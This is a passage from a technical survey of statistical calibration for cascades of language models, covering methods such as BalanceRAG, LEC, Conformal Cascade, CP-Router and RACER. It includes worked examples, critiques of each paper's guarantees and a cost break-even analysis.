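Steps 5 and 6 are sequential graphical testing, which Bretz and colleagues published in a medical statistics journal in 2009. It replaces two simpler corrections. Fixed-sequence testing requires the threshold pairs to be in a single order, and a grid has no obvious order. The Bonferroni correction needs no order, but it divides δ equally among all the pairs. A grid of 20 by 20 thresholds has 400 pairs, so with α = 5% and δ = 10% each pair would need at least 162 accepted answers without an error, compared with 45 for one pair tested alone.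 Much of that strictness is unnecessary, because neighbouring pairs make the same decision on nearly every question and their tests tend to pass or fail together. The Bonferroni correction is as strict as if each test were a separate chance to pass by luck.

### A three-by-three grid by hand

This invented example has 500 calibration queries, α = 5% and δ = 10%. The operator decided in advance to start from the strictest pair and to split each budget equally between the two looser neighbours. Each cell shows the number of accepted answers, how many of them were wrong, and the p-value.

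| | Large model strict | Large model medium | Large model loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model strict** | 260, 5 wrong, p = 0.009 | 310, 8 wrong, p = 0.026 | 360, 13 wrong, p = 0.14 |
| **Small model medium** | 295, 7 wrong, p = 0.019 | 340, 10 wrong, p = 0.045 | 385, 15 wrong, p = 0.19 |
| **Small model loose** | 330, 10 wrong, p = 0.057 | 365, 12 wrong, p = 0.08 | 405, 17 wrong, p = 0.27 |

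The strictest pair has a budget of 0.10 and passes. That budget is split equally between its two neighbours, and both pass at 0.05. Half of each neighbour's budget then goes to the centre pair, which passes at 0.05 with a p-value of 0.045. It would have failed with only one of the two contributions. The remaining budget is split equally among four pairs, which all fail at 0.025. The operator deploys the centre pair, which accepts 340 answers.

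A Bonferroni correction would test every pair at level 0.011 and certify only the strictest, with 260 accepted answers. Stage-by-stage certification would accept 300 answers, all from the small model at its loose threshold, because the large model fails its own test at every setting. In the centre pair, the large model gives 90 answers and gets 5 wrong, an error rate of 5.6%.

The result depends on how the budget passes from pair to pair. BalanceRAG's default rule gives every pair on the same diagonal an equal share, so the centre pair would get 0.033 and fail, leaving the operator with 310 answers. Fixed-sequence testing sends the whole budget along one path. A path that loosened the large model's threshold once and then the small model's twice would have reached 365 answers, but the operator would have had to pick that path before seeing the data.

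### Why the budget keeps the guarantee

A pair is bad if its true selective error rate is above α, and good otherwise. If every good pair were certified and its budget transferred, each bad pair would have a fixed share of the budget. These shares would add up to at most δ, since transfers never increase the total. In a real run, only good pairs can have transferred budget before the first bad pair is certified, so until then no bad pair has more than its fixed share. The probability that a bad pair's p-value is at or below its fixed share is at most that share. Adding these probabilities bounds the chance of certifying any bad pair by δ, however strongly the tests depend on one another.

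Because this covers all certified pairs at once, the operator can choose freely among them. The starting pair must be chosen using separate data. Otherwise, the operator could give the whole budget to whichever pair did best in the tests by chance.

BalanceRAG also depends heavily on its starting pair. It passes its error budget only to looser pairs, so if the starting pair fails, it certifies nothing. Jia and colleagues start from the pair that accepts the most answers among those whose p-value on the 40% is at most δ. On a fine grid, such a pair has only just passed. A normal approximation puts its chance of passing again on the other 60% at about 57%, before allowing for the luck involved in its selection. The paper's pseudocode requires only an observed error rate of at most α, which would reduce the chance to about one in five. The published coverage would be hard to reach with so many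 failures, so the experiments probably used a safer starting pair or averaged only the successful runs. An operator would do better to start with a pair several steps stricter.

### Results on three question sets

Jia and colleagues tested eight language models on TriviaQA, SQuAD v2 and Natural Questions, using half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with α and δ both set to 10%, they compared three ways of choosing a pair over 500 random splits. Choosing the pair with the most accepted answers among those with an observed error under 10% gave 81.2% coverage but met the target in only 40.2% of splits. Bonferroni met the target in every split with 51.9% coverage, and BalanceRAG met it in 94.2% of splits with 71.8% coverage.

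The next table compares coverage with that of other calibrated systems. "Stage by stage" adapts the procedure from *Trust or Escalate*, and "none" means that the researchers reported no usable thresholds. The figures follow from the researchers' error rates and counts of correct answers.

| Dataset and target | Model | Unaided only | Stage by stage | Retrieval always | BalanceRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
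| TriviaQA, 12% | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 53% | 55% | 64% |
| TriviaQA, 12% | Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 73% | 78% | 86% |
| SQuAD v2, 12% | Llama-3.2-3B | none | none | 81% | 79% |
| SQuAD v2, 12% | Llama-3.1-8B | none | none | 98% | 97% |
| Natural Questions, 17% | Llama-3.2-3B | 16% | none | 73% | 68% |
| Natural Questions, 17% | Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 96% | 99% | 99% |

On TriviaQA the gain from joint calibration is large. The stage-by-stage method's failures on SQuAD v2 are less convincing evidence for joint calibration. For all eight models, the stage-by-stage method failed at every target up to 13%, while BalanceRAG always found a pair of thresholds. But the stage-by-stage method failed exactly where the unaided model had no threshold that passed. Under the original procedure, the retrieval stage would then have handled every question and reached a coverage close to the "retrieval always" column.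 A failure at the first stage seems to have been counted as a failure of the whole cascade.

On SQuAD v2 and Natural Questions, BalanceRAG should therefore be compared with always retrieving, which usually kept slightly more correct answers. Always retrieving could use the whole calibration set and all of δ for its one threshold. BalanceRAG also picks the threshold pair with the most accepted answers, which may not have the most correct ones. With Qwen3-4B on Natural Questions, raising the target from 17% to 23% reduced BalanceRAG's correct answers from 802 to 777.

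In return, BalanceRAG uses less retrieval. At the targets in the table, Llama-3.1-8B answered 51% of TriviaQA questions, 22% of Natural Questions and 8% of SQuAD v2 without retrieval. These savings don't account for the computation needed for the uncertainty scores, which by default require 20 extra sampled answers per attempt.

Whether retrieval helps depends on how the answers are marked. The main experiments counted an answer as correct if its meaning was similar enough to the reference answer. By that measure, retrieval lowered Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 14.8%. When another language model marked the answers and gave credit for partly correct ones, retrieval raised the error rate from 12.8% to 26.9%. An error rate certified under one marking method is therefore not guaranteed under the other.

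### Capping retrieval as well as errors

An operator may also want to limit how often the cascade retrieves documents. Jia and colleagues compute a second p-value for each pair to test whether the share of questions sent to retrieval exceeds a cap α₂. The pair's overall p-value is the larger of the two. If a pair breaks either limit, the p-value for that limit is unlikely to be small, and the overall p-value is at least as large. The same budget procedure therefore guarantees both limits together with probability 1 − δ, without splitting δ between the two tests.

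The experiments do not match this definition. They used TriviaQA with a 15% error target:

| Model | Cap | Answered unaided | Answered after retrieval | Not answered unaided | Coverage without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 82.6% | 17.3% | 17.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 77.5% | 17.0% | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 53.2% | 12.8% | 46.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50% | 38.6% | 47.1% | 61.4% | 95.0% |

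Every question that the model does not answer unaided goes to retrieval, so Llama-3.2-3B must have retrieved documents for 46.8% of questions, more than twice the cap. The published results respect the caps only if one counts just the retrievals that led to an accepted answer. A 20% cap on all retrievals would require Llama-3.2-3B to answer at least 80% of questions unaided. On its own, the model could be certified at the 15% target for only 51% of questions, so probably no pair would satisfy both limits.

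### Searching the grid without a correction

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, calibrate a similar pair of thresholds for a language model that judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The judge first relies on its own knowledge, then on web search results, and abstains if it is still unsure. For every pair, the researchers compute an upper bound on the selective error rate with δ = 5%. Among the pairs whose bound is at most α, they deploy the one that accepts the most verdicts.

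Badshah and colleagues prove that the bound holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. But their search picks a pair after seeing the errors, and with many candidates, some bad ones will pass by luck. The main procedure does not correct for this, so the theorem does not cover the thresholds it deploys. The researchers acknowledge the problem and offer a Bonferroni version as a conservative alternative. The correction is large because their grid uses every distinct score, so 1,000 calibration questions can produce a million pairs. If a pair accepts all 1,000 verdicts and α = 20%, the uncorrected test allows about 179 errors and the corrected one about 135.

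Over 100 random splits, the average error rate stayed at or below the target for all 32 combinations of dataset, judge and answering model. This is good evidence that the method meets the target on average, but the paper's guarantee is that it does so in 95% of cases. With Qwen3-8B judging its own answers on TriviaQA and a 15% target, the average was 14%. Results typically varied by one or two points between splits, so a fair number of splits probably exceeded 15%, partly because of noise in the test sets. Neighbouring pairs are so similar that searching over them surely adds far less risk of missing the target than a million independent tests would, but the experiment does not measure how much it adds.

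Adding web search greatly raised coverage. At a 20% error target, the Qwen3-4B judge's coverage rose from 4% to 100% on the PopQA questions that Qwen3-8B had answered. Setting the thresholds jointly contributed little to this gain, since the same judge was right 84% of the time when it always searched, which would have met the target at full coverage. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, fewer than half of the top three web pages were the same for TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but the original thresholds still kept the average error rate below every target.

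### LEC and a rule that adds up scores

LEC, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, aims for an expectation guarantee on the selective error rate. For each query, let S be 1 if the cascade answers and Z be 1 if it answers wrongly. As long as the cascade sometimes answers, the selective error rate is at most α exactly when

E[Z − αS] ≤ 0.

This turns a condition on a ratio into a condition on an average. Each wrong answer scores 1 − α, each right answer scores −α, and each query without an answer scores 0. LEC deploys the loosest threshold for which the scores on the calibration set add up to −1 or less. At α = 5%, 19 right answers offset each wrong one. The running example passes with its original thresholds, since the rule allows up to 44 wrong answers among 900 accepted ones.

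For two models, LEC adds up the same scores over the whole cascade. Of the threshold pairs that pass, it chooses the one that accepts the most queries. The formula is the same for any number of models. Wang and colleagues also set each model's threshold separately with the single-model rule, and the combined system's error rate then exceeded the target. As in the running example, the second model receives harder queries than those used to set its threshold.

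On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-3B and a target error rate of α = 10%, LEC's error rate averaged 9.87% over 500 splits, compared with 8.78% for a binomial bound. LEC kept 60% of the model's correct answers, while the binomial bound kept 52%. Part of that gain comes from LEC's weaker guarantee, since it is designed to meet the target only on average.

Comparing a pair of models with its weak first model alone overstates the benefit of adding the second. On CommonsenseQA at α = 5%, Qwen2.5-3B alone gave 965 correct accepted answers, Llama-3.1-8B alone gave 1,579, and the two together gave 1,610. For targets from 5% to 20%, the pairs tested gave between 1% and 4% more correct accepted answers than the better of their two models alone.

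### Nine answers that break the proof

A score made of pure noise is a counterexample to LEC's theorem, as the section on single thresholds showed. The error in the proof is that it treats the future query as interchangeable with the n calibration queries at the chosen threshold, even though only the calibration queries were used to set that threshold.

Suppose we have nine answers, ordered from least to most uncertain: right, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong. With α = 50%, a threshold passes if it accepts at least two more right answers than wrong ones. Each of the nine is equally likely to be the future query, with the other eight as the calibration set.

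| Future query | Calibration answers accepted | Future query accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2nd or 3rd (right) | First 2 | Yes |
| 6th (right) | First 4 | No |
| 8th (right) | First 6 | No |
| 4th, 5th, 7th or 9th (wrong) | All 8 | Yes |

LEC accepts the future query in seven of the nine cases, and four of those answers are wrong. The selective error rate is therefore 4/7, or 57%, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 50%. This calculation uses the paper's definition of the threshold, which extends up to the next calibration score. If the threshold is set exactly at the last accepted score, the rule accepts two right answers and three wrong ones, for an error rate of 60%.

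This happens because a future query that the model answers incorrectly faces a looser threshold than one it answers correctly. Leaving an incorrect answer out of the calibration set makes the model look more accurate, so the rule accepts more answers. Leaving out a correct answer has the opposite effect.

The example could not occur if LEC's score were monotone, but loosening the threshold adds 1 − α to the score when the next answer is wrong and subtracts α when it is right. LEC's proof uses an argument from conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues showed to be unsafe without monotonicity. The error rate also depends on how the answers are ranked. If the same five right answers all came before the four wrong ones, the rule would accept the future query in all nine cases, with an error rate of 44%.

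With hundreds of calibration queries and a reasonable score, the excess is usually small. Angelopoulos estimated it for a closely related rule on ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, by redrawing the calibration data at random many times. The estimated excess was 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points before dividing by coverage. An operator can make the same estimate and lower α by that amount, though the estimate has no finite-sample guarantee. The correction matters more for the two-model version, because searching over pairs of thresholds is more likely to find a setting that does well on the calibration data by chance.

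### More stages, larger grids

With 20 candidate thresholds per stage, each extra stage multiplies the number of combinations by 20. The data requirement grows much more slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. The table gives the fewest error-free accepted answers that pass a Bonferroni test at α = 5% and δ = 10%:

| Model stages | Threshold combinations | Minimum accepted answers |
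|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 104 |
| 2 | 400 | 162 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 221 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 279 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 337 |

These answers can come from any stage, so a three-stage cascade that answers 80% of queries could collect 221 answers from about 280 labelled queries. Certifying stage by stage, with a last stage that accepts 10% of queries, took about 670 labelled queries. Joint calibration can therefore need less data even with the crudest correction. Real cascades make some errors, and the amount of data needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches α.

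Sequential graphical testing also loses power as stages are added, because more threshold combinations share the budget. Ten steps from the starting point, a two-stage grid splits the budget among 11 combinations, a three-stage grid among 66 and a four-stage grid among 286. With equal shares, each combination gets 0.9%, 0.15% or 0.03%, respectively.

For guarantees on average, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* bounds how far a search over m combinations can push the expected loss above its target. For losses between 0 and 1 and n calibration queries, the main term is

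√(ln(2m) / 2n).

Including a smaller second term, the bound for 1,000 calibration queries is 6.2 percentage points with 400 combinations and 7.3 with 8,000. Both exceed 5 points, so neither can guarantee a 5% target. With 10,000 queries, the bound falls to 2.0 and 2.3 points, so an operator could aim for about 3% and promise 5%. The paper also constructs cases in which the excess grows at this rate, so for this selection rule a better proof could improve only the constants.

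The computation also grows, because joint calibration needs every model's answer to every calibration query, including larger models' answers to queries that a deployed cascade would never send them. The counting must then cover every combination of thresholds in the grid, and Jia and colleagues expect that longer cascades will need more efficient searches.

An operator with many stages can avoid most of the statistical penalty by splitting the labelled data. They search all 8,000 threshold combinations on one half, rank the ten most promising, and run fixed-sequence tests on the other half, each at the full δ. The minimum for certification is again 45 accepted answers with no errors, however large the original grid was.

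## Prediction sets as the signal to defer

The cascades described so far decide whether to defer by comparing one number with a threshold. In Conformal Cascade, a method Dou and colleagues published in July 2026, each model instead lists the answers that remain plausible. The cascade returns an answer if the list contains exactly one and defers otherwise. It builds the lists with split conformal prediction, which controls how often they omit the right answer and so limits how many wrong answers the cascade accepts.

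### From scores to a set of answers

Split conformal prediction needs a question with a fixed list of possible answers and a score for each of them. A low score means a good fit, so one natural choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each of n labelled queries, compute the score of the right answer.
2. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
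3. For a new query, score every possible answer and keep those with a score of at most q. These form the prediction set.

If the new query and the labelled queries are exchangeable, the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. For example, with 99 labelled queries and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. The score of the new query's right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, and the set misses that answer only if its score is one of the ten highest.

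A smaller α gives a higher q and larger sets, because a set has to keep more candidates to miss the right answer less often. At α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

Conformal Arbitrage also makes a shortlist, but counts a miss only when the guardian would have chosen correctly. The prediction sets in this section must contain the right answer for a share 1 − α of all queries, including those far too hard for the small model.

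### Conformal Cascade on one query

Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so Dou and colleagues ask each model the same question 16 times, with some randomness in its replies. An answer's score is the share of draws that gave something else. Each stage has its own q, and all stages can use the same labelled queries. A new query then goes through the following steps:

1. Draw 16 answers from the current model and form the prediction set.
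2. If the set has exactly one answer, return it and stop.
3. If it has several answers or none, pass the query to the next model.
4. If the last model's set does not have exactly one answer either, return that model's most frequent answer. This is the fallback.

In the paper's example, a small model answers a four-option question:

| Option | Draws | Score | Kept at q = 0.50 | Kept at q = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
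| A | 10 | 0.38 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| C | 1 | 0.94 | No | No |
| D | 1 | 0.94 | No | No |

The cascade returns A at q = 0.50 but defers at q = 0.80, because B stays in the set. For a given model and calibration set, 0.50 corresponds to the larger α and 0.80 to the smaller one, so an operator who tolerates fewer errors will see this query deferred. The paper reverses this relationship when it describes 0.50 as the threshold for a small α, but its proof about costs has the direction right.

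Set size depends on the runner-up's share as well as the top answer's. A threshold of 0.80 keeps every answer that came up at least four times. If B, C and D had come up twice each, only A would have stayed in the set, and the cascade would have returned it. A rule based only on A's share would make the same decision in both cases, since A has 10 of 16 draws in each.

### Why accepted errors total at most Kα

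If stage k returns a wrong answer because it was the only one in its set, the right answer must be missing from that set, which happens with probability at most α. Each query stops at one stage, so with K stages the probability of an accepted error is at most Kα. To keep this probability to at most 5% with two models, the operator sets α to 2.5% at each stage. The stages can also have different values of α, which add up like the stage budgets in CompCRC.

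Each stage's q comes from all the labelled queries, not just those that earlier stages declined, so the proof avoids the problem of reusing calibration data that helped choose an earlier filter. But the bound also counts the second stage's misses on queries that the first stage has already answered, so it is often loose.

This bound, like any bound on the accepted-error rate, allows a much higher selective error rate when coverage is low. The next table shows this for the small model in a cascade of two Llama models at α = 10%. At this α, the small model's accepted errors can make up at most 10% of all questions on average.

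| Benchmark | Questions the small model answered | Highest error rate among those answers that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 85.6% | 12% |
| MMLU | 31.3% | 32% |
| MedMCQA | 22.0% | 45% |
| HellaSwag | 10.6% | 94% |

The actual error rates were probably far lower, but the experiment's logs did not keep them separately for each stage.

### The selection-preservation assumption

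Dou and colleagues show that the factor K disappears under an assumption they call selection preservation, which requires that, for every stage k, the set contains the right answer at least 1 − α of the time among the queries that end at that stage. Split conformal prediction ensures this only for all queries taken together. It may fail for the queries that produce a single-answer set, because a popular misconception can produce such a set as easily as a known fact.

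As evidence, they measured how often the final set missed the right answer over all queries. A low rate can't establish the assumption, because it averages over the stages. Suppose that in the 1,000-query example the sets miss the right answer exactly when a model's wrong answer is accepted. The overall miss rate is then 4.2% (42 of 1,000), below a target of 5%. But the sets miss the right answer on 24 (6%) of the 400 queries that reach the large model, so the assumption is false.

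A high average miss rate, however, is evidence against the assumption, because the average could not exceed α if every stage's miss rate were at most α. At α = 10%, seven of the 72 combinations of benchmark and model family had miss rates above 12%. The clearest case is Gemma on MMLU, where the miss rate was 12.8% on 9,830 test questions. The standard error from the calibration and test samples together is about 0.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Every rate was below the proven limit of 20%. An operator who needs a guarantee should therefore divide the target by K.

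Contrary to the paper's claim, the assumption does not limit the selective error rate even if it holds, because queries answered by the fallback also count as ending at the last stage. Suppose 1,000 queries reach that stage, 100 of them get single-answer sets, and half of those answers are wrong. If the other 900 sets each contain several candidates, including the right one, the miss rate is 5%, but half of the accepted answers are wrong.

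Other researchers correct for the selection instead of assuming it is harmless. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, let an analyst keep only the sets small enough to be useful. They bound the false coverage rate, the expected share of kept sets that miss the right answer. If only single-answer sets count as useful, this is the expected share of wrong answers among those returned. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, derive the best selection rule for known probabilities and then adjust it to give a finite-sample guarantee. A cascade would need such a correction at every stage.

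### Sets that contain every option

At α = 10%, the small model answered no questions in 33 of the 72 combinations. Dou and colleagues attribute this to broad uncertainty in the small model, but the calibration rule makes the problem worse. A right answer that never appears in the 16 draws gets a score of 1, the highest possible. If this happens on more than 10% of the calibration queries, q is 1 and every set contains every option, even when all 16 draws agree.

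Suppose the small model never produces the right answer on 120 of 1,000 calibration queries. Its draws are unanimous on 400 queries, including 12 of those 120, so 12 of the unanimous answers are wrong. Conformal risk control on accepted errors would let the model answer at least those 400 queries, since 12 errors are far fewer than the 99 allowed at α = 10%. The set-size rule lets it answer none, because of the 120 queries on which it never produces the right answer.

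The same thing can happen at the last stage. In 22 of the 72 combinations, the final set never missed the right answer, almost certainly because it contained every option. All the answers then came from the fallback, which Dou and colleagues describe as rare and which the guarantee does not cover. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the Llama cascade had a miss rate of zero, but about 44% of the answers it returned were wrong.

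### Results on 18 benchmarks

The accuracy experiments used 18 multiple-choice benchmarks and a small and a large model from each of four families. For each of the 72 combinations of benchmark and family, Dou and colleagues compared the best of 15 Conformal Cascade settings with the best of 12 simpler ones, which deferred by agreement between draws, by entropy or at random. Conformal Cascade was more accurate in 49 combinations, tied in 6 and less accurate in 17. Its average advantage was 0.7 percentage points. Its largest gain was 4.6 points, with Ministral on the mathematics benchmark MathQA. Its largest loss was 4.5 points, with Phi on the standardized exams in AGI-Eval. With Phi, it was also 1.4 points less accurate on each of MathQA and the biomedical benchmark PubmedQA.

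Both methods used the settings that scored best on the test data, so an operator should expect lower accuracy from either. The comparison also didn't account for cost, so a setting could score higher by sending more queries to the large model. Ten of the 15 Conformal Cascade settings accepted sets of up to two or three answers and returned the most frequent one. For those settings, the theorem limits how often the set omits the right answer, but not how often the returned answer is wrong. A better comparison is Ministral on MMLU, where Conformal Cascade was 83.7% accurate and an agreement threshold was 82.5% accurate at nearly the same cost.

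The loss on AGI-Eval raises a further doubt. Phi's small model never produced a single-answer set there, so every question went to the large model. Yet the cascade was 45.7% accurate, while the large model alone, using a majority vote over its draws, reached 51.0%. Dou and colleagues attribute the gap to the fallback, which picks the most frequent answer within the set instead of the most frequent answer overall. But the most frequent answer has the lowest score, so every nonempty set contains it, and the two choices can differ only when answers tie.

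The same objection applies to some of the gains. The Llama cascade answered 7.2% of the hardest MMLU-Pro questions correctly and its large model alone answered 3.4%, although the cascade deferred every question to that model. Dou and colleagues attribute this gain to removing rare answers, but that can't change the winner of a vote. Tie-breaking or some other implementation difference must explain both gaps. If such differences can move accuracy by several points, an average advantage of 0.7 points is weak evidence for the deferral rule.

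### Choosing between a standard and a reasoning model

*CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the prediction set to decide whether a question needs a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Despite its name, CP-Router is a cascade as defined here, because the standard model processes every question first. That model's probabilities for the answer options give the scores used to build the prediction set. If the set is small, typically a single option, the system returns the standard model's answer. Otherwise, it calls the reasoning model.

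The user does not choose α. The system tries a range of values on the test questions, without their labels, and picks the one that maximises

3 × H(set sizes) + H(one answer or several).

H is entropy, a measure of how evenly cases are spread over categories. The first term rewards a wide spread of set sizes. The second is highest when half of the sets contain a single answer, which pushes the system towards an even split however accurate the standard model is.

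If α were fixed in advance, wrong answers returned from single-answer sets would make up at most α of all questions on average. In CP-Router, α depends on the test questions and isn't an error target, so the operator does not set a limit on the standard model's errors. The reasoning model's errors have no limit either, so CP-Router does not guarantee a final error rate.

With a standard model and a reasoning model, both Qwen-based with 14 billion parameters, CP-Router used 7% to 23% fewer tokens than the reasoning model alone on six benchmarks. Its accuracy ranged from 1.7 points lower to 0.7 points higher. A plain threshold of 0.6 on the standard model's top probability did about as well on high-school mathematics, with 85.2% accuracy and 5.8% fewer tokens, compared with CP-Router's 84.7% and 7.3%. On elementary mathematics, the same threshold was 2.6 points less accurate than CP-Router,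 with nearly the same token saving. CP-Router's best result was on a Chinese chemistry test, where it was 82.9% accurate, compared with 82.1% for the standard model and 71.6% for the reasoning model, and used 68% fewer tokens than the reasoning model.

### Edge-cloud conformal alignment

A guarantee can hold on average even if the sets usually miss the right answer on one type of query. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) aims for reliability given the particular query. Its cascade of a small "edge" model on a device and a larger model in the cloud returns a prediction set instead of a single answer. This suits uses such as a radio base station that can try every direction in the set.

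No method can ensure that useful sets contain the true answer with a stated probability for every query, whatever the data look like. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the unknown truth with the cloud model's probabilities. In their main experiments, an edge set is acceptable if the cloud model gives the answers in it a combined probability of at least 80%. The system decides which sets to trust as follows:

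1. Run both models on a collection of reference inputs and record the cloud model's probability for each edge set. This needs no labels.
2. Use some of these inputs to train a predictor of that probability from the edge model's output.
3. Pool the remaining reference inputs with a batch of new ones and rank them all by the prediction.
4. Remove inputs from the bottom of the ranking until the estimated share of unacceptable sets among the remaining new inputs is within a chosen limit. The removed new inputs go to the cloud.

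With 500 reference inputs and a batch of 100, the estimate in step 4 is

(100/501) × (1 + unacceptable reference sets remaining) / (new inputs remaining).

If 60 new inputs remain, along with 44 reference inputs that have unacceptable sets, the estimate is 15%. The proof uses the ratio of the number of unacceptable new sets to one plus the number of unacceptable reference sets. This ratio does not rise on average as screening proceeds, so the system can use the data to decide when to stop.

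The guarantee limits the average share of unacceptable sets among the inputs that the edge model handles, but it does not show which sets are unacceptable. A batch in which the edge model handles nothing counts as having no unacceptable sets. The guarantee also does not cover accuracy against the true answers, so if the cloud model is confidently wrong and the edge model makes the same mistake, the edge set still counts as acceptable.

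On TeleQnA, a set of multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, Huang and colleagues required 75% of the edge sets to be acceptable. Their method, conformal alignment, deferred about 60% less than a plain confidence threshold, but its sets were about 20% larger. They estimated the cloud model's probabilities from ten sampled answers per question, so the standard of comparison was rough. Conformal alignment met the target on both TeleQnA and CIFAR-100. The plain threshold met it on TeleQnA, where the edge model was underconfident, but failed on CIFAR-100, where the edge model was overconfident.

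### RACER and sets of models

*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a set of models instead of a set of answers. A router scores each of seven language models from the query alone. RACER keeps the models whose scores meet a threshold, runs them all and combines their answers by a vote. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains at least one model that would answer correctly. A "null model" stands for abstention and counts as the correct choice when all seven models would be wrong.

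This guarantee does not cover the final vote. A set with one correct model and three that give the same wrong answer counts as a success, but a majority vote returns the wrong answer. The guarantee also does not rule out wrong answers when the set includes the null model, because RACER abstains only when the set contains no real model. If all seven real models would be wrong and the set contains the null model and two real ones, the set counts as a success but the user gets a wrong answer.

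On CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, the sets failed on just under 10% of questions at α = 10%, as intended. The final accuracy was never above 51%. In these accuracy tests, Hao and colleagues chose α and the voting method on validation data to maximise accuracy, so α was a tuning setting and not an error limit. Voting raised the average accuracy over four benchmarks from 60.9% to 62.1% with the strongest router and from 57.0% to 60.6% with the weakest. RACER made up to 58.6% fewer model calls than running all seven models and was often more accurate.

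### Open-ended answers

Conformal Cascade works only when each question has a finite list of answers. A model that writes free text may produce 16 different sentences with the same meaning, each with a score of 15/16. Dou and colleagues suggest clustering such answers but leave this to future work.

The proof requires that a cluster never mixes right and wrong answers. If "5 mg" and "5 g" end up in the same cluster, the set can contain the right dose while the cascade returns the wrong one. Splitting a right answer across two clusters is less harmful. It makes the score worse at picking out the right answer, so the cascade defers more often, but the error bound still holds as long as calibration uses the same clusters.

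The clustering must also work the same way on calibration queries and new ones. During calibration, the operator must form the clusters from the query and the sampled answers alone, and only then check which cluster contains the right answer. Using the right answer to adjust the clusters would make the calibration scores too low and the sets too small, because a new query has no known answer to use.

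Sometimes none of the model's candidate answers is correct. To cover this case on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Su and colleagues asked the standard model for its four most likely answers and added a fifth option, "Others". The system answered 32.9% of the problems with the standard model and was 77.9% accurate, 1.1 points below the reasoning model alone. A set that contains only "Others" can count as correct under the guarantee, but it has no answer to return, so a cascade would have to defer.

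## What a cascade costs, and guarantees on spending

A cascade runs the small model on every query, including those it then passes on. If it passes on too many, it costs more than sending every query straight to the large model, however good its error guarantee is.

### The break-even share

Let c₁ and c₂ be the average costs of running the small and the large model on one query, and let p be the share of queries that the small model answers. The expected cost per query is

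c₁ + (1 − p) · c₂.

Calling the large model every time costs c₂, so the cascade is cheaper exactly when p > c₁/c₂. The saving, as a share of c₂, is p − c₁/c₂. Dou and colleagues work this out for c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2.7. The cascade then breaks even when the small model answers 37% of queries. If it answers 80%, the cascade costs 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.54, a saving of 43%.

With K stages, let r_k be the share of queries that reach stage k. The expected cost is

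c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + r_K c_K,

and the cascade beats the last model alone if the earlier stages together cost less than (1 − r_K) · c_K.

Real cascades often fall short of the break-even share. At α = 10%, the small model in Conformal Cascade answered more than the break-even 37% of questions in only 31 of the 72 combinations of benchmark and model family. In the other 41, using the large model alone would have been cheaper. If the large model cost ten times as much as the small one, the break-even share would be 10% and the cascade would save money in 39 combinations. In the remaining 33, the small model answered no questions, so the cascade would not save money at any price ratio.

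The formula leaves out the cost of deciding whether to defer. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) adds a term for it, which raises the break-even share to (c₁ + c_decision)/c₂. This term can be large. Conformal Cascade draws 16 answers from each model, and the figures above apply to an operator who would otherwise draw 16 answers from the large model. If the operator would otherwise call the large model only once, the small model's 16 draws cost 5.9 times as much as that call, provided each draw is charged in full.

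c₂ should also be the large model's average cost on deferred queries, which may be higher than its average on all queries. Commercial providers charge by the token, and Zellinger and Thomson (2025) found in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* that language models write longer answers to harder questions.

### Break-even at late-2026 prices

In October 2026, Anthropic charged $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and $4 and $20 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5, according to Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance* (2026). Opus 5.5 also splits the same text into about 30% more tokens, so processing that text costs about 5.2 times as much as with Haiku. For 1,000 queries, each with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens under Haiku's tokenizer, Haiku costs $3.50 and Opus $18.20. Every query goes to Haiku first, so the cascade saves money only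 if Haiku answers more than 19% of them without Opus. If Haiku answers 80%, the cascade costs $7.14, which is 61% less than sending every query straight to Opus.

Two details of the price list can change the break-even share a lot. The comparison site LM Market Cap lists the newer Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price, which would lower the share to 2.5%. Prompt caching raises the share. When many queries begin with the same long instructions, the provider charges less to process them again, and Anthropic's discount is 95% on the larger model, Opus 5.5, and 90% on Haiku 4.5. For a workload that is almost entirely cached input, the price ratio falls to about 2.6 and the break-even share rises to 38%.

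### When the last stage is a person

In the 1,000-query example, let one query cost 1 at the small model, 10 at the large model and 200 for a person:

| Stage | Queries received | Cost per query received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Large model | 400 | 10 | 4,000 |
| People | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Whole cascade | 1,000 | 25 (average) | 25,000 |

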